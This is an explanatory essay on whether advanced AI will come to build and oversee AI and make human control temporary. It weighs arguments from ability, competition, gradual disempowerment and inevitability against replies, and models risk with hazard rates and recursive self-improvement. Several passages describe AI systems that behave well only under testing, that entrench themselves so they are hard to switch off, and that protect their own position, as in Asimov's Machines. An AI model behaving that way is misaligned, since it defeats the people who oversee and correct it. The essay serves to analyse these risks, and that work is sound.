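# Whether advanced AI will come to run itself and make human control temporary

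## What is claimed, and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that once needed human thought, such as writing code, answering customers or sorting benefit applications. People design these systems, decide where to use them and can, at least in principle, switch them off. Some observers expect this human control to be temporary because they think AI systems will take over both building and supervising other AI systems. Some of them also conclude that a government or company gains nothing by holding back from using AI today, since AI systems will end up in control anyway.

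The reasoning has four steps.

1. AI will build AI: the systems will do the research and engineering that produce their successors.
2. AI will oversee AI: other systems, and not people, will do the everyday checking of what AI systems do.
3. People will be unable or unwilling to take authority back.
4. So restraint in deployment now, meaning limits on where existing systems work and how much they may decide, is pointless.

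Each of these steps can be true without the next. If a company let its AI design the next model but left the decision to release it with a human board, step 1 would be true, but step 2 need not be. If a tax office used one AI system to check another's work on ten thousand files a night but could go back to human inspectors within a month, step 2 would be true and step 3 false.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions that events will confirm or refute. Step 4 is advice, and it follows from the predictions only if we add a premise about what restraint is for.

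### Butler, Asimov, Turing and Good

The idea is older than the computer. Samuel Butler put it forward in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He argued that people were breeding machines much as natural selection breeds animals, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He recognized that machines still needed people to reproduce and thought this would remain true for a long time, but he called the outcome "simply a question of time". He expected the machines to treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs.

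Then, in a letter that is at least partly a joke, Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He accepted something close to the first three steps but concluded the opposite of the fourth. If destroying the machines was impossible, he argued, people had already become servants, both unable to destroy them and content not to. Step 3 still includes both the inability and the contentment.

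In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines run the world's economy well. TV Tropes' *The Evitable Conflict*, a reader-written guide, describes them as ten levels removed from human construction, so the story is also an early picture of step 1. The Machines begin to make small errors that harm members of a movement against them, and Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they quietly protect their own position while doing as little harm as they can. There is no war or shortage, but the head of the world government is horrified, and Calvin tells him that humanity never really had command of its future.

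The mathematician Alan Turing argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and pointed to Butler's later novel *Erewhon*. But *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark of Turing's from 1951, in which people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" and would merely feel humbled. The two remarks leave open how long people could control the machines by turning off the power.

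I. J. Good, a statistician and Turing's wartime colleague, wrote about the subject over forty years, and his views changed. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) included step 1 but not step 3. He wanted a single such machine, under the control of the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

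His best-known version came in a paper usually dated 1965, in which Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first of these machines would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often drop that proviso, although the good outcome depends on it. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good had changed his mind about whether people could keep control. He now thought that international competition would leave them unable to prevent the machines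 from taking over.

### What control is

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing about "loss of control" to AI for never defining control. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because luck isn't reliable.

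This definition usefully separates two parts of control, setting goals and achieving them. The people in Asimov's story get peace and plenty, which they would probably have asked for. But the Machines now choose the course, and nobody can choose another. On this definition, the people have lost a good deal of control, though the loss is easy to miss because nothing has gone wrong for them.

Achieving a goal takes a loop like the one Chin and colleagues describe: sense what is happening, decide, intervene, then sense again. The loop also needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances it meets. A thermostat can't keep a room warm in a blizzard if its heater is too weak, or if it reads the temperature only once a year. When the work is done by others with their own goals, as a delivery company's is by its drivers, their goals have to fit those of whoever they work for. And people must be able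 to change a goal after setting it.

Control therefore comes in degrees, and one always has to ask who has it and at what level. A driver may lose all say over the route while the company still controls deliveries. Treating control as a matter of degree also helps with Calvin's objection, which some writers on AI make in earnest, that people cannot lose what they never had. Nobody has ever steered an economy the way one steers a car, but a government that can correct a bad policy after a year has more control than one that cannot correct it at all, and calling both "not in control" obscures that difference.

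Human control here means that people can set the goals a system serves, see what it does, and change or stop it in practice as well as on paper. Chin and colleagues care about a broader question, whether people can get what they want from the world, with or without authority over AI systems. An argument about deployment needs the narrower definition.

### An office that lets software approve refunds

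The words "in practice" are the most important part of the claim, as an ordinary example shows. Suppose a retailer gets 4,000 refund requests a day. A clerk needs three minutes for each, so one clerk can handle 160 in an eight-hour day and the office employs 25 clerks.

The retailer buys software that reads each request and recommends an answer, and a clerk approves or rejects each recommendation. The clerk is a human *in the loop*, meaning a person who must approve each decision. Human control can still weaken through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. A clerk who has agreed with the software five hundred times in a row may not read the next request closely.

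A year later the retailer lets the software approve refunds by itself and keeps one supervisor *on the loop*, meaning that she watches a screen and can halt any payment. If she did nothing else all day, she could read 160 cases, or 4% of them. Her job description still lets her overrule the software or turn it off. But if she turns it off, 3,840 requests a day pile up, because the 24 clerks who knew how to deal with them have left.

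So the supervisor will not turn the AI off unless there is a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and argue that control depends on the second. She still has all her formal authority, but she has lost most of her practical authority without anyone taking it from her.

The story holds even if the software is simple and works well. If the retailer kept five clerks who ran the office by hand for one day a month, they could not clear the full load, but they would know how the work is done and could train others. The retailer would then have much more control over the same software. The difference is *reversibility*, which is whether an institution that has handed a task to AI could take it back, and how much money, effort and time that would take.

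The supervisor's job is harder when the AI is an *agent*, a system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, without a person approving each one. A refund agent might write to the customer, query the courier, correct the stock record and then pay the refund. At a dozen actions a case, the supervisor has 48,000 a day to monitor. Agents differ a good deal. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a scheme that profiles them by autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much they can bring about), the complexity of their goals, and generality. The refund agent scores low on generality but high on autonomy, which is what makes it hard to supervise.

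Step 1 would add another layer through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. The policy writer Dean Ball separates a weak form, in which AI helps with work that people direct, from a strong form, in which AI plans and makes its successor by itself. Under the strong form, no engineer at the supplier would have designed the next version of the refund agent, so the supervisor would have no one to ask why it behaves as it does.

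### Three ways control could end

Control could end because AI systems *seize* it by acting against the people who run them, gathering access and resources, and blocking attempts to stop them. People could also *give it up by choice*, if a parliament or a company openly decides that machines do the job better and gives them the authority. Or people could lose control through *gradual dependence*, as in the refund office, without any one decision that they would recognise as handing it over. Writers on AI call the society-wide version gradual disempowerment.

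Chin and colleagues cite a related division by the philosopher Adam Bales, between AI systems that dominate people, systems that undermine people's power to get what they want, and systems that play the key role in settling humanity's future. His categories describe the condition people end up in, but sorting by the route to that condition is more useful here, because a remedy for one route may do nothing for another. For example, monitoring and secure computers help against seizure but do nothing for a retailer that has dismissed its clerks, while keeping some clerks does little against a system that copies itself elsewhere.

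Only seizure requires the AI to gain control. In gradual dependence, people can lose control without anything else gaining it, and Chin and colleagues stress that systems far below superhuman ability can cause this. One of their cases is an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against the airline's own policy, with no plot involved. The loss was small and presumably recoverable.

Real cases may combine these routes, as Asimov's story does. People chose the Machines and came to need them, and then the Machines took steps to stay. Someone who says that human control "will end" may mean any of these routes, so it helps to ask which.

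### What the fourth step needs

Restraint also comes in two kinds. *Restraint in development* slows or stops work on more capable systems. Fourie lists proposals ranging from a coordinated pause whenever new models show dangerous abilities to a halt on all work towards superintelligence. Fourie also reports the view that an effective worldwide moratorium is unlikely. *Restraint in deployment* limits where existing systems are used and what authority they get. The retailer practises it by letting software approve refunds of up to £50 only.

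Doubts about the first kind do not automatically apply to the second, because a worldwide moratorium needs rival states to agree, while a single retailer can decide on a £50 cap. The retailer still faces the pressure Good worried about, since its competitors may process refunds more cheaply. That pressure is weaker for a tax office, which has no competitors.

Even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, the conclusion that restraint is "pointless" needs two more assumptions. The first is that restraint is worth something only if it preserves human control for good, so that ten or thirty extra years count for nothing. The second is that choices made now will not affect how control ends or what the systems aim at afterwards. Good clearly disagreed in 1959. A more modest claim, that the disadvantages of restraint outweigh its benefits, may be right in particular cases, but someone would have to estimate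 both.

The argument is also circular. Step 3 predicts that people will be unable or unwilling to take authority back. Their ability to do so depends in part on whether institutions keep the staff, skills and habit of working without AI, and restraint in deployment helps keep them. If enough people accept step 4 and give up, they help make step 3 true. The prediction therefore cannot be an independent reason for giving up, at least where the danger is dependence. The circularity is weaker where the danger is that a very capable system seizes control, since a few trained staff would not be much of an obstacle.

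### What evidence could bear on each step

The relevant evidence for step 1 comes from measuring how much of the research and engineering inside AI companies is done by AI systems, and whether people still choose the problems and judge the results. The share of code that AI writes is easier to count but is weaker evidence. Most such figures come from the companies themselves, so outside checks deserve extra weight.

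Researchers can test step 2 by planting faults or bad behaviour in one system's work and counting how many instances another system catches. They can also test scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them supervise systems more able than themselves. If those methods work well, AI could do most of the checking while people keep real authority, and step 2 would come true without bringing step 3 any closer.

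Step 3 concerns both the ability and the willingness to take authority back, so it needs several kinds of evidence. Reports of incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions can show who noticed, how long it took, and whether the attempt to stop them worked. Governments' attempts to take back decisions they had handed to software are evidence about both ability and willingness, while surveys and policy documents are evidence about willingness. Each case in which people recovered authority counts against the claim that handing it over is always final. Such cases count for less against a forecast about future systems, because the software involved was mostly far simpler. A failure to take authority back from simple software would be more informative.

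For step 4, the history of technologies that states or professions held back can show how long restraint lasted and what people did with the time. How much the time was worth to them is partly a question of value, so this history cannot settle it.

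## Arguments that human control cannot last, and the replies

People who expect human control to end usually give one of four reasons, and in conversation they often switch between them. Someone may first claim that AI systems will be smarter than we are and then, when a listener doubts that this settles the matter, argue that a rival would build them anyway, which is a separate claim with different weak points.

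### The argument from ability

Katja Grace and two colleagues set this argument out in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a page on a research group's wiki. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, at least where competence matters.
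3. AI systems will also be able to make decisions that nobody handed to them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people do not control the future.
5. So people will lose control of the future.

"Better" can mean that the systems think well, or only that they are cheap or fast. Speed alone might matter a great deal. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that microprocessors run roughly a million to a billion times faster than neurons. Even at the low end, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person takes. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's observation that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

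People often direct others who know more than they do. Shareholders who could not run an airline appoint a board that can dismiss its chief executive. Voters with no training in economics remove finance ministers. A judge who could not have designed a bridge decides between two engineers who disagree about why it fell. Grace and her colleagues list a related counterargument, that owning software that far outperforms them does not generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes.

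The fourth premise is therefore the doubtful one. The staff of a supermarket chain make millions of decisions a day, but the owners still control the chain because they can change its goals and replace the staff. We need to know whether the arrangements that let owners, voters and judges control the experts they rely on would also work on AI systems. These arrangements depend on at least three conditions: the expert gains by serving the people in charge, those people can check the results, and other experts gain by exposing bad work.

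Human experts such as chief executives have incentives to cooperate, because they want a salary and a good reputation and want to avoid prison. Hendrycks points out that even selfish people need other people to get what they want, whereas AI systems eventually might not, and that people may have little to offer a very advanced system in return for its cooperation. But developers train their AI systems, which gives them an influence over the systems' aims that shareholders don't have over managers. That influence is imprecise. If people reward a system for answers they believe are true, they may teach it to tell them what they expect to hear.

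Checking whether an AI system can be trusted is harder still. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies, and must hire someone to run it. Many adults apply, and the dishonest ones can do as well in interviews and work trials as the honest ones. Hendrycks gives the real example of Volkswagen, whose cars kept their emissions low during official tests but polluted freely on the road. An AI system that could tell when it was being tested might do the same.

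But Cotra's analogy leaves out some advantages that people have over AI systems. A developer can copy a model a thousand times, put each copy in a different situation and compare what they do, which the child cannot do with an applicant. The developer can also try to inspect the model's internal workings, although researchers still understand those only in part. How hard it is to check a system's work also depends on the task. A person can check a mathematical proof, or test a bridge by loading it with lorries, without being as clever as whoever made it. It is much harder to check a thirty-year economic plan, or to tell whether a system is behaving well only until it no longer needs to.

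Rivalry among experts may also carry over only partly to AI. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a term he takes from Thomas Hobbes, in which a group of AI systems work together, with human help, to restrain any single system that seeks power. He admits that this would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the systems colluded against people. Two copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so they would check each other less well than two engineering firms would.

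So the conditions hold to some degree, and better for some tasks than for others. That makes it hard to draw a conclusion about control from a forecast about ability. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three camps. Two of these expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds in every field, within years, but they disagree about control. One thinks that whoever builds it first will keep it under control and dominate everyone else, and the other thinks that nobody will be able to control it.

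In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap, G, as the capabilities of AI systems minus the capacity of developers, institutions and governments to understand, limit and interrupt what those systems do. If capabilities grow faster than the capacity to control them, G widens. But a widening gap does not show that control has failed, because the safeguards may still be more than adequate, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. The ability argument shows that keeping control will probably get harder, but not that it is impossible.

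### The argument from competition

The second argument can begin with systems that are no cleverer than people, as long as they are cheaper or faster.

1. Organisations that let AI systems act without waiting for a person will be faster and cheaper than those that keep people in the loop.
2. In a market or an arms race, the faster and cheaper organisations displace the others.
3. Nothing will stop this competition.
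4. So the organisations that survive will be those that took people out of the loop.

Hendrycks describes how companies could give up control through a series of reasonable decisions. At first, a company's staff check everything its AI system produces. When they have found nothing to correct for months or years, the company drops the checks to save money. Once the system has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, the managers start giving it vague instructions, such as to produce a new campaign. The system can carry these out more easily with access to a bank account and the power to hire people, so the managers grant those as well. Companies that refuse to give their systems this freedom fall behind.

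The pressure is worst in war. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if only the enemy does it. Each side may rationally accept that risk, although both would prefer that neither had to.

Unlike most writers, Hendrycks also argues that competition selects among the AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs only three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects this to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, if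 one system is easy to switch off and another is so much a part of daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, more systems of the second kind will remain in use over time, even if nobody designs that outcome.

*The selfish machine* quotes an objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them. LeCun is right about the systems' origins, but those origins do not rule out the selection Hendrycks describes, which starts when many systems compete for users.

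The other objection came from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, whose post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complains that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments instead of a formal model of the kind used in evolutionary biology and economics. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use are lax, meaning that they break rules when they can get away with it, and that users copy lax agents 10% more often than strict ones each time they replace their software. After about 48 rounds of replacement, half of all agents will be lax. But if inspectors find and delete more than one in eleven of the lax agents in every round, the lax share will shrink for as long as they keep doing so.

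The numbers are made up, but they turn the claim that "natural selection favours selfish AI" into a comparison between two rates: how much users gain from lax agents and how many of those agents inspectors catch. Hendrycks has reason to worry about the second rate. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many people behave well when they might be caught and badly when they might not. Clever agents could do the same, in which case inspectors would mostly catch the less clever ones.

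The best reply to the competition argument as a whole is that regulation can restrain competition. A restaurant would save money by turning off its refrigerators at night, but food safety law binds its rivals too, so a careful restaurant does not go out of business for keeping them on. A rule that a person must approve every refusal of a medical claim would protect careful insurers in the same way. Hendrycks accepts the point. He cites American aviation, where the regulator approves aircraft designs before they enter service and deaths fell by 95% over twenty years. He also thinks that governments can agree on limits for AI, as they have for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He claims only that competition will win "by default", if nobody organises to restrain it.

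Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, can have some of the same effect without rules on how companies run their offices. Suppose the retailer with the refund software saves £720,000 a year by dismissing 24 clerks at £30,000 each, and the unsupervised software wrongly refuses £1 million of refunds. If customers cannot get their money back, the retailer is better off without the clerks. If courts make it repay only the refunds, it is still £720,000 ahead, because it owed customers that money anyway. But if they also make it pay another £1 million in compensation, it has lost £280,000 by dismissing the clerks, and it would probably do better to rehire a few to check the doubtful cases.

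Liability works only if the harm comes to light. One of Hendrycks's imagined agents is instructed to avoid getting caught breaking the law unless the profits exceed the fines. If victims discover only one wrongly refused refund in four, courts have to make the retailer pay four times as much in each discovered case to deter it equally. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It is therefore reasonably effective against wrongly refused refunds, but not against a catastrophe that does many times more damage than the company could pay for.

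Both remedies need an authority that can enforce them on every competitor. A national government has that authority over insurers, banks and hospitals. Nobody has it over rival armies or over AI companies in different countries, so the remedies there depend on treaties and on each side being able to check that the other is keeping them. The competition argument is therefore strong for weapons and for the race to build more capable models. It is much weaker for a tax office, although a tax office will still face budget pressure.

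### The argument that societies will stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how people could lose control without any sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any machine trying to take power. They build it from six claims, which come down to this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose and partly because they could not function without people.
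2. AI systems will increasingly do the work and the thinking that these systems now need people for.
3. As that need shrinks, people will have less influence, and the systems will have less reason to serve them.
4. Each system that drifts away from serving people makes the others harder to correct.
5. So people could lose their influence over all of them, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people's unplanned influence on society matters more than the deliberate kind, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it. In their example, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because they too can do useful work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer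 spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, the wages would stop, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

States similarly depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Historians such as Charles Tilly have argued that this need pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might resemble one, and with automated surveillance and weapons it would have less to fear from protest.

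Culture is the least familiar of the three. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. An idea that AI systems pass to one another could survive without human followers. A small early case is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A short prompt can now bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies.

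The central argument is that these three systems may fail to keep one another in check. Voters can use the state to correct an economy that stops serving people, but the correction may leave them with less power. In one scenario, companies replace workers with AI, and their profits rise while wages fall. They spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so secure laws that let them replace more workers. Voters demand help, and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on the AI companies. This relieves the poverty, but the government now gets its money from the companies and citizens get theirs from the government, so citizens have lost the leverage that paying taxes gave them. If they then worry that AI systems are shaping public opinion and ask the state to regulate the media, they give still more power to a state that needs them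 less.

Kulveit and colleagues call relying on the state to solve the economic problem "shifting the burden", because everything then depends on the state staying responsive to people. They describe a milder and a more severe way of losing economic power. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. In the severe version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

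*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. A simple model in Kulveit and colleagues' own paper, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, shows why this assumption matters. In the model, wages first rise as AI takes over some tasks, because workers become more productive at the rest, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If progress stopped while wages were still rising, workers would be better off than before and societies would still need them. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore requires AI to come close to doing all the work that people do.

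Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over authority does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why each of these would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people's influence would weaken in each area, but they are less specific about when recovery becomes impossible, and they list finding such tipping points as an open research question.

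Another objection is that people do not need to work to matter. Amadori and colleagues' third camp, which expects AI to take over many jobs without overturning civilisation, thinks people will still take part in the economy, at least as owners and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection with a historical example from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. The English landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs, because the economy grew so fast that new wealth soon dwarfed the old.

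Societies also sometimes look after people they do not need. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work but receive a large part of public spending, because they vote and their children care about them. Norway has had great oil wealth since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. Neither case is decisive, because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, hospitals and tax offices, and pensioners live among workers whom everyone needs. But both suggest that habits and laws can outlast the conditions that produced them, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

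Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect the limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because every limit gives up some profit and so gives someone a reason to get around it. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control. Yet they believe that intervention is possible now, so people who cite their paper to show that the loss of control is certain are claiming more than they do.

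### The argument from inevitability

Some writers think that even if each of those trends could be resisted in principle, human control would still end because the course of technology is largely fixed.

1. Once the prerequisites for a useful technology exist, somebody will develop it.
2. AI that replaces human workers and decision-makers entirely will be far more useful than AI that assists them.
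3. So somebody will develop and use such AI, and those who hold back change only who does it and when.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and thought the human era would end soon afterwards. He doubted that even frightened governments could prevent it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that another gets there first. His case for inevitability therefore rests mostly on the competition argument, and a treaty that bound every country would answer both equally well.

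Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that we can't choose AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. They think somebody will inevitably build the kind that replaces workers because it is more useful. As evidence, they point to cases where different people developed the same things independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after some ten thousand years apart, both had intensive farming, bureaucracies and monumental buildings. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and conclude that people can delay the course of technology but not change it.

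The examples of simultaneous invention support the claim that people will invent what they are able to invent. They are much weaker evidence about who will control the invention. Bell and Gray's near-tie suggests that the telephone was coming whatever either man did. But for much of the twentieth century a government department ran the telephones in Britain and a private company ran most of them in the United States, and the technology did not determine which arrangement a country adopted. Human control of AI depends on where institutions use it, how much authority they give it and whether they can take that authority back, and simultaneous invention is not evidence about any of these.

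Several people replied to the Mechanize essay. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects total determinism and argues that differential technology development is achievable, meaning that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, such as defences relative to the dangers they guard against. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what takes agency away from people. The most telling reply may be *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author claims to be more of a technological determinist than most. It observes that the Mechanize founders argue at length that technology determines how societies turn out, but spend only a paragraph and a half, without evidence, on the claim that a highly automated world will be very good. Their advice depends on that second claim, because if the outcome were inevitable and bad, it would be better to reach it later.

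Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the broadest case on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), about six months before the Mechanize essay. They argue that AI will change the world much as electricity did, over decades and under human direction. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we should worry more about the power people give a system than about its intelligence, and that ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs can keep that power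 in check. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

Slow adoption is a good reply to the inevitability argument's idea that a powerful invention takes over society by itself. But adoption can be fastest in the setting where step 1 is at issue. An AI company that uses its own models for research has no factory to rebuild and no hospital regulator to satisfy, so slow adoption elsewhere is little evidence of how fast that company will move. Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment, which could take fifty years. It mainly gives institutions time to notice a problem and respond, and Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on institutions using that time.

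### How far off is "eventually"?

Defenders of all four arguments can fall back on the same claim. When someone points out that a rule has worked or that adoption is slow, they can answer that human control will still end *eventually*. That is true only under a particular assumption, though it seems hard to dispute because anything we keep risking seems bound to happen at some point.

Let h(t) be the chance of losing control in year t, provided that people still have it when the year begins. The chance of keeping control through n years is then the chance of getting through each of them in turn:

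(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

If h, the yearly risk of losing human control, stays at 2%, the chance that control lasts n years is 0.98ⁿ. That chance falls to a half after about 34 years and to 13% after a century, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk is constant, then, it is correct to say that humans will eventually lose control.

Suppose instead that the risk of losing control is 2% a year for the first ten years and halves every decade after that. The chance of keeping control then levels off at about 67%, or about 74% if the risk declines smoothly at the same rate rather than in steps. People would more likely than not keep control for good, even though the risk never reached zero.

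Whether loss of control is certain depends on the sum of all the yearly risks. If the sum grows without limit, control will eventually be lost. If it settles at a finite number, and no single year brings certain loss, there is a chance that control is never lost. Loss can be certain even when the risk falls every year. If the risk is 2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum still grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of keeping control would take about 600 trillion years to drop to a half.

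| Yearly risk of losing control | Still in control after 50 years | After 100 years | For good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 36% | 13% | 0% |
| 2%, halved every ten years | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| 2% divided by the number of the year | 91% | 90% | 0% |

"Eventually" might mean within a lifetime or after the sun dies, and only the first could matter to a government now deciding what to do with AI.

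Nobody has measured h(t), and the arguments above are best read as claims about whether it will rise or fall. It rises if AI capabilities keep outgrowing the means of control, and falls if inspectors, courts and treaties improve faster than the AI systems do. Even very pessimistic forecasts can imply a fall. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. This implies an average risk of at least 5% a year during that decade. Only ten points remain for all other years, so his forecast implies that this particular risk will be far lower after 2040 if humanity survives until then.

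The calculation also assumes that control is lost once and cannot be regained. That is realistic if an AI system far more capable than people seizes power, but not if an office has come to depend on its software and could, with some trouble, hire and train clerks again. Suppose the risk of losing control stays at 2% a year, but people who lose it have a 10% chance each year of regaining it. Over the long run, they would be in control for five years out of every six. A constant risk leads to permanent loss only if step 3 is right that the chance of recovery is zero or close to it.

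## How much of AI development is now done by AI

The risk of losing control depends partly on how fast AI capabilities grow, and they could grow much faster if AI systems did the research that leads to better AI systems (step 1). For a long time, the main evidence that this was happening came from AI companies' own statements about how much code their models wrote. Then METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

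A pace that has doubled once may not double again. Whether it does depends largely on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

### When improvement would feed itself

AI researchers spend much of their time making software more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable model. The easiest improvements tend to come first, so each doubling of efficiency usually takes more research than the one before. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple total research to double efficiency.

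Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. The time it takes, relative to the last doubling, is therefore

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and at r = 1.2 about 11% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few go like this:

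| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 119 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 48 |

So progress speeds itself up only if r is above 1, and even then it may start slowly. At r = 1.2, software would become 32 times as efficient in four years, compared with five years at a steady pace, which is less sudden than Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would double faster and faster, with infinitely many doublings within about nine years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, and nobody knows how capable the systems would be by then.

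Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a government trying to respond, because the starting pace matters too. If there were so many AI researchers that the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, software would become 32 times as efficient in about ten months at r = 0.7, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

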